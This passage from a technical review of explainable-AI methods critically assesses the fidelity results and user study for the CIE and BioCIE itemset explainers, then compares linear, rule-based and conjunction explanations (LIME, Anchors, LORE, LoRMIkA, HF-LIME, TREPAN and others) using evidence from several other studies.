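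CIE also builds global explanations by ranking itemsets by how many records each one covers and how many it alone covers. On TREC, CIE reached a fidelity of 76% with 40 itemsets, whereas LIME needed 70 units and MUSE needed 80. But TREC has 50 classes, so at least ten of them had no itemset. Those classes can contain at most 24% of the questions, excluding any class that CIE assigns by default.

The paper on disease-treatment extraction reports class-wise fidelity on BioText for explanations of different sizes:

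| Units per class | BioBERT: CIE | LIME | MUSE | LSTM: CIE | LIME | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.698 | 0.641 | 0.633 | 0.679 | 0.652 | 0.615 |
| 20 | 0.752 | 0.690 | 0.669 | 0.720 | 0.710 | 0.646 |
| 30 | 0.819 | 0.757 | 0.716 | 0.786 | 0.739 | 0.701 |
| 40 | 0.842 | 0.795 | 0.778 | 0.833 | 0.785 | 0.754 |
| 50 | 0.890 | 0.831 | 0.805 | 0.871 | 0.828 | 0.793 |

CIE leads at every size, by 1.0 to 6.2 points over LIME. However, with 50 itemsets for each of eight classes, an explanation can contain up to 400 itemsets, and Moradi and Samwald tested them on 731 passages. At that maximum there is more than one itemset for every two passages, so the explanation summarises very little.

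### Results for BioCIE

BioCIE, which uses medical concepts as items, was the subject of experiments on three datasets. BioText has more than 3,500 passages in eight classes. AIMed has more than 2,000 passages from biomedical abstracts, and the classifier decides whether each one describes an interaction between proteins. The third, Hereditary Diseases, has more than 550 articles about 26 diseases. Moradi and Samwald trained three classifiers on 90% of each dataset and explained their labels for the remaining 10%. The following table gives the fidelity for single predictions next to each classifier's accuracy:

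| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy | BioCIE | LIME | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioText | BioBERT | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.849 | 0.775 |
| BioText | LSTM | 0.892 | 0.908 | 0.836 | 0.771 |
| BioText | support vector machine | 0.835 | 0.922 | 0.807 | 0.758 |
| AIMed | BioBERT | 0.931 | 0.925 | 0.852 | 0.788 |
| AIMed | LSTM | 0.904 | 0.931 | 0.855 | 0.783 |
| AIMed | support vector machine | 0.810 | 0.910 | 0.834 | 0.770 |
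| Hereditary Diseases | BioBERT | 0.908 | 0.889 | 0.830 | 0.755 |
| Hereditary Diseases | LSTM | 0.875 | 0.915 | 0.828 | 0.746 |
| Hereditary Diseases | support vector machine | 0.806 | 0.921 | 0.793 | 0.761 |

Greedy scored between 0.641 and 0.691, and Random between 0.441 and 0.495.

BioCIE's fidelity can be compared with BioBERT's accuracy, though the paper doesn't do this. BioBERT gave 91.7% of the BioText passages their true label, so a list of the true labels, which contains no information about BioBERT, would have a fidelity of 0.917, the same as BioCIE's. On the other two datasets, the true labels agree with BioBERT slightly more often than BioCIE does. High fidelity to an accurate classifier can therefore result from predicting the true labels well, without any information about the classifier.

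The results for the support vector machine are more informative because it made more mistakes. It mislabelled 16.5% of the BioText passages, but BioCIE disagreed with it on only 7.8%. BioCIE must therefore have reproduced more than half of the mistakes, and the same calculation shows this for the other two datasets. This is evidence that the itemsets describe the classifier, as long as BioCIE didn't learn them from the same passages.

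The class-wise scores, averaged over the three classifiers, were as follows:

| Dataset | BioCIE | LIME, 50 words | MUSE | Greedy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioText | 0.885 | 0.831 | 0.752 | 0.758 | 0.493 |
| AIMed | 0.907 | 0.843 | 0.771 | 0.749 | 0.514 |
| Hereditary Diseases | 0.881 | 0.829 | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.517 |

Moradi and Samwald also measured how many units each method needed to reach an average fidelity of 80% on BioBERT's labels. BioCIE needed 4 for a single prediction, 22 per class and 110 for a global explanation. LIME needed 5.5, 35 and 150, and MUSE never reached 80%. These figures count itemsets rather than concepts, so a pair of concepts counts as one unit.

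For the global explanations, they selected units that cover many passages but rarely give the same passage conflicting labels. They criticise decision sets for removing this kind of overlap, but their own selection also penalises it.

The test sets were small. For Hereditary Diseases, the test set was ten percent of the articles, which is about 55, or roughly two per disease. BioCIE's lead of 5.9 points over LIME for BioBERT on this dataset amounts to about three articles. The limit of 22 itemsets per disease allows up to 572 itemsets across the 26 diseases, about ten times the number of test articles.

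### The headline gains

In the highlights of the main paper's journal version (March 2021), Moradi and Samwald state that confident itemsets improve fidelity by 9.3% "over other methods", but they don't explain which scores they averaged. For BioCIE, they claim a gain of 11.6% for single predictions, which matches its average lead, in percentage points, over LIME (8.4) and MUSE (14.8). BioCIE's nine scores average 0.915, LIME's 0.832 and MUSE's 0.767.

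For the main paper, the same calculation gives CIE an average lead over LIME and MUSE of 8.1 points if each dataset counts equally and 6.2 if each score does, not 9.3. The second figure is lower because CIE's lead is larger on text, and each text collection has only one score while each tabular dataset has three.

The same calculation doesn't reproduce BioCIE's claimed class-wise gain of 7.5% either. BioCIE leads MUSE and the largest LIME explanations by an average of 9.8 points, and LIME alone by 5.7.

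Averaging over two rivals also makes the improvement look larger than a comparison with the better one would. For single predictions, BioCIE's average lead over the two is 11.6 points, but its lead over LIME, the stronger rival on all three datasets, is 8.4.

### Mining and scoring on the same instances

Fidelity shows how well itemsets predict new labels only if the instances used for scoring were not also used for mining. None of the three papers makes clear whether the two sets of instances were separate. In the biomedical experiments, Moradi and Samwald trained the classifiers on one part of the data and produced explanations for the other, but they don't specify which part they mined for itemsets.

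In the loan table, with min_conf at 0.5, CIE mislabels only applicant 14, scoring 2.46 for the wrong class and 1.00 for risky. Now suppose each record also contains the applicant's account number. Applicant 14's number appears in only one record, so it has a confidence of 1.00 for risky, and so does its combination with "missed payment". The score for risky rises to 3.00, and CIE gets all 16 labels right. The account numbers don't help label a new applicant, because none of them match.

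In a test set with about two articles per disease, many words and concepts would occur in only one article and have a confidence of 1.00 for whatever label the classifier gave that article. If BioCIE mined itemsets from the same articles used to measure its fidelity, it could reproduce even the classifier's mistakes by memorising them.

One published value suggests that the mining used more than the test set. In an explanation for BioText, the concept "small cell carcinoma of lung" has a confidence of 0.96. Confidence is a ratio of two counts, and it can round to 0.96 only if the concept occurs in at least 23 passages. That would be over 6% of a test set of about 365, which is a lot for one type of cancer in a dataset about many diseases, but well under 1% of the whole dataset. The value doesn't show whether the mining also included the test passages.

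Instances that match no itemset raise a related problem, because the default class can agree with the classifier's prediction without any explanation. Bobek and Nalepa prevent this by setting fidelity to 0 whenever an explainer could not produce an explanation.

### Agreement near the boundary

Moradi and Samwald treat fidelity as a measure of how well an explanation approximates decision boundaries. But it counts every explained instance equally, and most instances can lie far from any boundary. Suppose that 17% of the instances in a two-class problem are close to the boundary. An explanation that is always right elsewhere and no better than a coin toss near the boundary has a fidelity of

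0.83 × 1 + 0.17 × 0.5 = 0.915

This is almost exactly CIE's best score on Adult, but an explanation that is equally reliable everywhere could also get that score. Distinguishing the two would require measuring fidelity separately for instances near the boundary, such as those to which the classifier gives similar probabilities for two classes. The three papers contain no such measurement.

Matching labels also doesn't show that an explanation uses the same features as the classifier. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* treats this as a separate property, internal fidelity, which is hard to assess. For a black box, one can compare how the explanation and the classifier rank features by importance. Moradi and Samwald didn't make this comparison.

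Even between explanations of the same type, the one with higher fidelity may not be more informative. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) measures both fidelity and relevance, which is how much insight an explanation gives into the prediction. LIME had an advantage in fidelity, but its relevance was lower than a competing method's on 15 of 16 benchmarks and equal on the other.

### How the rival methods were set up

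Moradi and Samwald wrote their own version of MUSE from its published description and had to adapt it to text, where its rules check for frequent words. MUSE summarises a whole classifier in a few rules, so its explanation of a single prediction was only the rules that applied. A low score for MUSE could reflect the use of frequent words, the small number of rules or the implementation. The comparison on tables is closer to MUSE's intended use, and CIE's class-wise lead there is only 0.9 to 2.9 points.

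For LIME, they used the publicly available program and limited it to ten features per prediction in the biomedical experiments. They don't describe how they turned the weights into a label, although the method can change the result. If LIME's constant term is 0.9 and the weights add up to −0.3, the linear model gives a probability of 0.6, which supports the class, but the sum of the weights alone would count against it.

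In the BioCIE experiments, the items differ too, since MUSE used words, so BioCIE's lead combines the effects of confident itemsets and a medical vocabulary. Testing a version of BioCIE that uses words, or a version of LIME that removes whole concepts, would separate these effects. On TREC, where CIE used ordinary words, it was still 6.6 points ahead of LIME, so the vocabulary is probably not the only reason.

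### Identical scores on BioText

The two biomedical papers report the same BioText scores for single predictions, but they describe the experiments differently:

| | BioCIE paper | Disease-treatment paper |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data | 90:10 split, about 365 test passages | 2,924 and 731 passages |
| Items used by MUSE | words | medical concepts |
| LIME's fidelity, BioBERT and LSTM | 0.849 and 0.836 | 0.849 and 0.836 |
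| MUSE's fidelity, BioBERT and LSTM | 0.775 and 0.771 | 0.775 and 0.771 |
| CIE's fidelity, BioBERT and LSTM | 0.917 and 0.908 | 0.917 and 0.908 |

A score of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.02 on 365 passages and 0.013 on 731. Scores from two separate tests would usually differ by one or two percentage points, and changing MUSE's items should add to the difference. Six matches to the third decimal are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Most likely, both tables come from one experiment and one of the descriptions doesn't match that experiment. Moradi and Samwald don't comment on the identical scores.

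The scores also don't seem to be simple fractions of the passages in either test set. No whole number of passages out of 731 gives 0.849, 0.775 or 0.771, and none out of 365 or 366 gives 0.917, 0.908 or 0.771. The scores may be averages over several runs, although neither paper mentions any. Until someone clarifies this, the two sets of BioText scores should count as one result, not as two that confirm each other.

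### The user study

Moradi and Samwald also asked 20 researchers and postgraduate students in AI and related fields to rate explanations. Each participant received 18 instances from Adult, Compas, TREC and SMS Spam. For each instance, they saw the classifier's label, the true label and an explanation from CIE, LIME or MUSE. They gave it scores from 1 to 5 on four criteria: how easy it was to understand, how easily they could infer the classifier's logic from it, its size, and its relevance to the task. The average scores were:

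| Instances rated | CIE | LIME | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 3.33 | 2.74 | 1.24 |
| Tables | 3.49 | 2.91 | 2.24 |
| All | 3.41 | 2.83 | 1.74 |

In their comments, participants praised the confidence values as a simple measure of strength, the way itemsets show the combined importance of several features, and the small size of the explanations. But CIE's average is only a little above the middle of the scale. If participants gave whole-number scores, MUSE's average of 1.24 on text means that at least 76% of its scores there were the lowest possible. The paper reports only averages, so it isn't clear how much the participants disagreed. Moradi and Samwald also don't mention whether participants knew which method had produced each explanation.

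These ratings measure whether people liked the explanations and thought they understood them. Participants didn't have to predict the classifier's output for another instance. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' study, readers of MUSE's explanations correctly answered nearly all the questions they were asked about a network's behaviour. The two studies used different data and kinds of explanation, but the contrast suggests that explanations can be useful even when people rate them low.

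People can also give high ratings to an unfaithful explanation. For example, "stadium" looks relevant to a question about a place whether or not the classifier used the word. Främling, Westberg and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values*, argue that nobody can trust an explanation with poor fidelity, however convincing users find it. CIE's fidelity is high on the labels in these experiments, but its ratings can't show that its itemsets contain the features the classifier used.

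Both biomedical papers cite this study as evidence that people find confident itemsets easier to interpret. Neither includes a new user study, so the ratings don't cover explanations made of medical concepts, and no doctors took part.

### Independent tests

No other research group appears to have replicated these experiments or tested CIE against other explainers. The two biomedical papers extend the method to new data, but they come from the same authors and compare it with the same explainers. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) measured the fidelity of LIME, SHAP, Anchors and LORE on tabular data, but not CIE. The experiments with CFIRE and LUX did not include CIE either.

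A replication could settle several open points with modest effort. It would mine itemsets from one part of the data, score them on another, report how many instances match no itemset, and give LIME and MUSE the same items as CIE. Moradi and Samwald have made BioCIE's source code public, and most of the datasets are standard.

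## How conjunctions compare with linear models and rule lists in other studies

Other researchers have compared conjunctions with linear explanations and with rules for a whole classifier, but they did not test CIE. The results depend on the measure. When the classifier is a decision tree, rule-based explainers can be better than LIME at identifying the features the tree used. But in a benchmark of how well explainers reproduce a classifier's labels around one instance, LIME matched or beat the best rule-based method in most cases.

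### Recovering the features a classifier used

One way to test an explainer is to apply it to a classifier people can read. Motallebi and colleagues trained decision trees with at most five levels on 11 datasets and treated them as black boxes, which let them compare the features a tree had used for an instance with those identified by BARBE, LIME and Anchors.

They measured the precision P of each explanation, here the share of the named features that the tree had used, and its recall R, the share of the tree's features that the explanation named. They combined the two in a score that gives more weight to precision:

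F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

They also compared the order of importance of the features, using a measure called rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to the top of the list. With 5,000 generated neighbours per instance, the results were:

| | BARBE | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average F0.5 | 0.662 | 0.559 | 0.515 |
| Datasets with the highest F0.5 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Average rank agreement | 0.455 | 0.476 | 0.406 |
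| Datasets with the highest rank agreement | 6 | 1 | 4 |

BARBE was clearly the best at identifying features. LIME had the best average for ranking them, although it came first on only one dataset. Conjunctions in general had no advantage, since LIME's average was higher than Anchors' on both measures.

F0.5 favours precision, which puts LIME at a disadvantage because it ranked all the available features and so had high recall and low precision. Suppose a tree uses four of ten features. A list of all ten has an F0.5 of 0.45, while a rule that names only two of those four scores 0.83. With F2, which favours recall, the list would score 0.77 and the rule 0.56. Motallebi and colleagues prefer precision because an explanation that names a few correct features is still trustworthy.

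Decision trees also favour rule-based explainers, because the path an instance takes through a tree is a conjunction of thresholds. A similar test on a linear classifier with known weights might favour LIME, but the study doesn't include one. The researchers chose BARBE's method of ranking features because it agreed best with the features the black box used, which is close to what the test measures. They also left out LIME's explanations when its model gave the predicted class a very low score, but kept all those from Anchors, which has no comparable score.

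The researchers also tested BARBE's fidelity to a real black box, a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. When they changed the features that BARBE rated most important by one to two standard deviations, the network's accuracy on 100 instances fell steadily. This suggests that the features matter to the network. However, the researchers didn't change other features by the same amount for comparison, or repeat the test with LIME or Anchors.

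Motallebi and colleagues compare explanations on text by what looks reasonable to a reader. In their example, a support vector machine labelled the sentence about tensions and conflicts in a movie as negative. LIME gave "movie" a weight of 0.10 and "conflicts" 0.06, while Anchors returned only "conflicts". Motallebi and colleagues object that "movie" can't justify a negative label. But the classifier may have learned to associate the word with negative reviews, in which case LIME's explanation would be correct to include it.

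### Agreement with the classifier around one instance

In 2022, Naretto, Bodria and colleagues, in *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods*, compared the fidelity of several explainers on three datasets. They included SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the features using Shapley values from game theory, and LORE, which trains a decision tree on generated neighbours and returns the path of the explained instance as a rule. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and two kinds of boosted trees and explained 50 test records. The following table averages their results over the three classifiers:

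| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | LORE | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| German Credit | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Compas, three classes | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.47 |

LIME equalled or beat LORE in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and classifier. Nevertheless, Naretto and colleagues conclude that rule-based explainers perform better than those that score features. They base this on a ranking that combines fidelity with stability, which they measure as

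L = maximum of |e(x) − e(x′)| / |x − x′|

where e(x) is the explanation for an instance x, and x′ is any similar instance. A high value means that similar people get very different explanations, but the paper treats high values as good. On German Credit, LORE's values were between 622 and 757 and LIME's between 2.5 and 26. By the formula, LORE was therefore the less stable of the two. Even this comparison is doubtful, because the explanations consist of weights in one case and rules in the other, and the size of a difference depends on how one converts a rule into numbers.

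The fidelity scores also have problems. For LIME and LORE, the researchers measured agreement on the same neighbourhood of generated instances they had used to fit the explanation, and high agreement is easier to reach in some neighbourhoods than in others. If 95% of LIME's generated instances have the same label, an explanation that always predicts this label has a fidelity of 0.95. LORE takes at most half of its neighbourhood from the explained instance's class, so always predicting that class would score no more than 0.5. For explainers that don't fit a predictive model, the researchers built a simple one from the explanation. This conversion may partly account for the low scores of SHAP and Anchors.

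Some of the printed standard deviations are also impossible. For example, one of LORE's results on Adult has a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.43, but values between 0 and 1 with this mean can't have a standard deviation above 0.14. Small differences between the explainers therefore mean little, though Anchors does worse on Compas by too wide a margin to dismiss on these grounds.

The same benchmark shows that an explanation can closely match a classifier's labels even when its importance scores poorly reflect the features' effects. Naretto and colleagues removed features in the order of importance given by LIME, SHAP and a third method, and measured how strongly importance correlated with the effect on the classifier, with 1 being the best possible value. LIME scored between 0.03 and 0.34 and SHAP between 0.19 and 0.57. For the logistic regression on Adult, LIME's fidelity was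 0.98 but its correlation was only 0.10, even though the classifier was itself a linear model.

### Comparing conjunctions with each other

Rajapaksha and colleagues compared LoRMIkA with Anchors and LORE but not with a linear explanation. They argue that linear models explain poorly when features are correlated, because a model can give a large weight to any of the correlated features and still predict well. Confidence has a similar weakness, as in the earlier example of features A and B.

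Their results for a random forest on Adult are typical of the smaller datasets they tested:

| | Anchors | LORE | LoRMIkA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Coverage of the neighbourhood | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Lift | 0.97 | 1.82 | 4.19 |
| Features in the rule | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

No single LoRMIkA rule can have both the coverage and the lift in the last column. Coverage multiplied by lift equals class support, which can't exceed 1, but 0.83 × 4.19 is about 3.5. LoRMIkA searches separately for the best rules by each measure, so the figures must describe different rules. They don't show that any one rule is short, broad, reliable and strongly associated with a class. Anchors and LORE each return one rule for the prediction, and that rule is scored on every measure.

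The methods also measure lift in different neighbourhoods. Rajapaksha and colleagues explain that the neighbourhood of Anchors, as they computed it, contains only instances with the predicted label. The base rate there is 1, so lift equals confidence and cannot exceed 1. LORE's balanced neighbourhood allows a lift of up to about 2. LoRMIkA caps the ratio between classes at five to one, so a rule for the rarer class can have a lift of up to about 6. Differences in lift therefore reflect how each method samples more than the quality of its rules.

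One of their examples shows a drawback that high precision can have near a decision boundary. A random forest gave a defendant a 65% probability of belonging to the high-risk class. Anchors returned a rule with conditions on ten of the person's eleven features. LORE's rule was "age at most 27", and LoRMIkA's combined an age between 26 and 29.25 with a violent reoffence. The anchor is precise because it describes almost nobody else. LORE's rule is easy to remember, but the forest seems unlikely to classify everyone up to 27 as high-risk.

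The differences were greater on Covertype, a dataset of 581,012 patches of forest. When the classifier was a decision tree, the average anchor had 28.5 features, and its coverage rounded to zero. Depending on the classifier, average confidence ranged from 0.67 to 0.93 for LORE and from 0.80 to 0.97 for LoRMIkA. LoRMIkA always took about 38 seconds per explanation, while LORE took from 7 seconds to almost five minutes.

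Rajapaksha and colleagues also ran each explainer ten times on the same instances. LoRMIkA used the same features every time, while Anchors and LORE did not. But several entries in the table for this test are identical to those in the coverage table, including the standard deviations. Two of these are for a support vector machine on Covertype, which the researchers say they never managed to run. In the remaining entries, the average overlap between the features from two runs was 0.63 to 0.85 for Anchors and 0.67 to 1.00 for LORE.

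Bobek and Nalepa saw the same variation in their experiments and attribute it to randomly generated data. They also found that LORE and EXPLAN can produce "phantom branches", parts of a decision tree that contain generated instances but no real ones. A rule from such a branch may describe the classifier correctly, but only for generated instances. Their explainer, LUX, therefore generates less data and relies more on clusters of real instances.

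### When a linear explanation suits the boundary

For the diagonal boundary in the earlier example, a linear explanation is exact, while CIE's itemsets reach a fidelity of 89%. The opposite happens if the classifier assigns class 1 only when both x₁ and x₂ are at least 0.5. One itemset then describes the class exactly, but no straight line does. Among lines with the slope of the diagonal, the best is

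x₁ + x₂ = 4/3

which still mislabels one twelfth of the square, or about 8%.

Whether this matters for a local explanation depends on the instance. Near the point (0.5, 0.9), the boundary is a straight vertical line, so a linear explanation of a small neighbourhood can be exact. Near (0.5, 0.5), the boundary has a corner, and shrinking the neighbourhood doesn't help because a corner has the same shape at every scale.

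*When Should We Use Linear Explanations?* (Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët, 2022) proposed a method called APE. Before explaining a prediction, APE checks the boundary around the instance to determine whether a linear model would be a reliable explanation. It also provides counterfactuals, which are similar instances with a different label. APE chooses the form of explanation for each prediction, so one classifier can need linear explanations in some places and rules in others.

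Researchers have also tried to bend the linear model. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, introduced HF-LIME, which replaces LIME's weighted sum of features with a weighted sum of hinge functions such as

h(x) = max(0, x − t)

This function is zero up to the threshold t and then rises in a straight line. An explanation can use it to represent debt as having no effect up to a certain amount and raising the risk above that amount. The method can also multiply two hinges. The product is positive only if both features are beyond their thresholds, so it is a gradual version of a conjunction.

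HF-LIME also changes the sampling. It draws all its instances from the neighbourhood of the instance being explained, whereas LIME gives distant instances less weight. HF-LIME takes this technique from LEMON, an earlier method that fits a linear model, as LIME does. Comparing the three methods therefore helps to separate the effect of the sampling from the effect of the hinges.

Shrestha and colleagues tested them on five datasets with three classifiers: naive Bayes, a random forest and a neural network. They measured the typical difference between the probabilities from the explanation and those from the classifier, as a root mean squared error. The following table averages their results over all datasets and classifiers for three of the six neighbourhood widths:

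| Width of the neighbourhood | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| LIME's default (2.2 to 4.2) | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Even LIME is close to the classifier in a narrow neighbourhood, but its errors are severe at its default width, which the researchers consider too large to be local. On a breast cancer dataset, its error for the neural network was 0.985, whereas answering 0.5 every time would have given an error of at most 0.5.

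Across all settings, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's. If LIME's error is 100, LEMON's is about 53 and HF-LIME's about 36, so most of the improvement comes from sampling rather than from replacing the linear model with hinges. At a width of 1.0, the hinges helped most with the random forest, where they cut LEMON's average error almost in half, compared with only about a fifth for the neural network. This difference is plausible because a forest combines many thresholds, so its predictions change in steps.

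The test favors LEMON and HF-LIME because it draws its 50,000 instances in much the same way as these methods draw their training instances. HF-LIME also wasn't the best in every case, since LEMON had a lower error (0.228 versus 0.287) for the neural network on the breast cancer data at the default width. The study includes no rule-based explainers, so it shows only that some linear and nearly linear explanations are better than those from the version of LIME that Moradi and Samwald compared with CIE.

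LIME's large errors are consistent with its fidelity of about 0.97 in the benchmark by Naretto and colleagues. If a classifier gives a class a probability of 0.99 and the explanation gives it 0.60, the error is 0.39, but both predict the same label. The two studies also measured agreement in different neighbourhoods.

The best form of explanation depends mainly on how the classifier uses its features. Conjunctions suit a classifier whose output changes at fixed values of a few features. A weighted sum suits one that adds up many small contributions, provided the boundary is nearly straight across the neighbourhood. Users with a black box usually can't tell in advance which kind they have, so they need a test such as APE's.

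### Rules for a whole classifier

Explaining a whole classifier with rules brings a different problem, because the rules must cover every instance and still be few enough to read. Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, compared five programs that extract rules from a trained model. They applied them to neural networks with two hidden layers, trained on 15 datasets. The main differences were:

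| Program | How it finds rules | Fidelity | Size and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5Rule-PANE | learns rules from real and random instances labelled by the network | highest overall | by far the most and longest rules; no gaps or overlap |
| TREPAN | grows a small decision tree by querying the network | lower than C4.5Rule-PANE, higher than the other three | few rules; no gaps or overlap, but rules for every class on only five datasets |
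| RxREN and RxNCM | find ranges of single features that matter to each class | lower than TREPAN | fewest rules; much overlap, with gaps on four and eight datasets |
| REFNE | looks for combinations of up to three items that lead to one class | lowest overall | often thousands of rules; gaps on most datasets |

REFNE is the closest of these to CIE. It looks for single values that always lead to the same class, then pairs of values, then triples, and divides numerical features into ranges. Its results suggest that short, highly reliable conjunctions may fail to cover a classifier. On a dataset of chess positions, it found a few candidate rules, but none reached the required fidelity of 50%, so it returned no rules. CIE is less strict because it accepts itemsets with exceptions and adds up their votes. Vilone and Longo replaced REFNE's method of dividing numerical features with a simpler one,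 which may have lowered its scores.

A single test in a TREPAN tree can require that at least m of n conditions hold, which an itemset cannot do. The classifier in the earlier example, which outputs "yes" if at least 11 of 20 features hold, has 167,960 prime implicants, but one such test describes it completely. Part of the difficulty of covering a classifier with conjunctions therefore comes from the rule language rather than the classifier.

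Vilone and Longo rated each program on eight measures, including fidelity, the number of rules, their length and their overlap. They then used the Friedman test, which checks whether some methods consistently rank above others, and found no overall winner. The programs can still differ in fidelity, because ranks on different measures offset each other in a combined test. C4.5Rule-PANE, for example, ranks first on fidelity and last on size. The paper also reports a Friedman statistic of −1414 for all datasets together, which must be an error because the statistic can't be negative.

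Longer rules tended to have higher fidelity, though the correlation was only moderate. Vilone and Longo conclude from this that the evidence doesn't support a trade-off between size and the other qualities. But such a trade-off would produce a positive correlation between length and fidelity. The contrast between C4.5Rule-PANE and the programs with the fewest rules also suggests a trade-off.

None of these programs is a good test of rule lists. TREPAN comes closest, since one can write any decision tree as a list with one rule per leaf. Each rule in that list states all its conditions, so the order doesn't matter. A true rule list can be shorter because the order of its rules implies some of the conditions, though readers in a small study by Lakkaraju and colleagues found such a list harder to use.

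### Predicting what a classifier will do

When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced Anchors in 2018, they compared it with LIME by asking people to predict a classifier's output on new instances, which tests whether they had learned anything from the explanations. Participants predicted more precisely and with less effort when given anchors than when given linear explanations or none. They could decline to answer when they weren't sure, which suits anchors because a reader can see whether an anchor's conditions hold for a new instance and skip the question if they don't. The result shows that people know when to apply an anchor, but not that they can predict the classifier's behaviour everywhere.

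In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed a stricter test of LIME, Anchors and three other kinds of explanation, using both text and tabular data. Participants had to answer every question. In one task, they studied examples with explanations, then predicted the classifier's labels for new instances shown without explanations. In the other, they saw an instance with its label and explanation, then predicted the label for a changed version of the instance. In both tasks, the researchers compared the results with those of people who had seen the same examples without explanations.

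They also balanced the instances so that the classifier was wrong as often as it was right. Otherwise, participants could have predicted an accurate classifier's output well just by giving the true answer.

Few of the explanations clearly helped. LIME improved participants' predictions on tabular data, and an explanation based on similar examples helped them predict the effect of changes. There was no clear evidence that Anchors helped. Participants' ratings also didn't predict how useful the explanations were, which weakens the evidence from the user ratings of CIE.

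The results of the two tests may be compatible. With anchors, people can answer reliably about the cases an anchor covers. When they have to answer every question, most cases may fall outside the anchors they have seen, while a linear explanation gives them some basis for answering all of them. Which result matters more depends on whether the user can safely leave a case undecided.

### Why the scores can't be pooled

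Researchers use the word "fidelity" for several different quantities. On the loan table, the single rule "missed payment, therefore risky", found as an explanation for applicant 14, could get any of these scores:

| What one counts | Score |
|---|---|
| the explained applicant only | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| all applicants the rule matches | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| all applicants, with unmatched ones counted as errors | 3/16 = 0.19 |
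| all applicants, with unmatched ones labelled "safe" | 13/16 = 0.81 |
| as above, but compared with actual repayment | 10/16 = 0.63 |

A score from generated neighbours would differ from these figures and depend on how many of the neighbours had no missed payment. None of these figures shows whether the classifier used the missed payment, which the tests on decision trees do measure.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations* (Bobek and Mozolewski, 2026) shows how far local and global scores can diverge. Bobek and Mozolewski used LUX to generate one rule for each instance in several datasets. Each rule was right on the instance it was meant to explain, so the local score was 100%. But each rule also applied to some neighbouring instances, where it could contradict their own rules. To evaluate all the rules together, they let the matching rules vote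 on each instance, weighted by confidence, much as CIE's itemsets do.

They then reduced the contradictions by adding a condition to rules that were too general. For two conflicting rules, the program takes the nearby instances that satisfy both and finds the single threshold that best separates their classes. Across 1,350 combinations of settings, this lowered their measure of contradiction by an average of 10.6%. They report that it preserved fidelity, but they computed fidelity from the true labels instead of the classifier's predictions. This report calls that accuracy, and it can't be compared with the fidelity of LIME, LORE or CIE.
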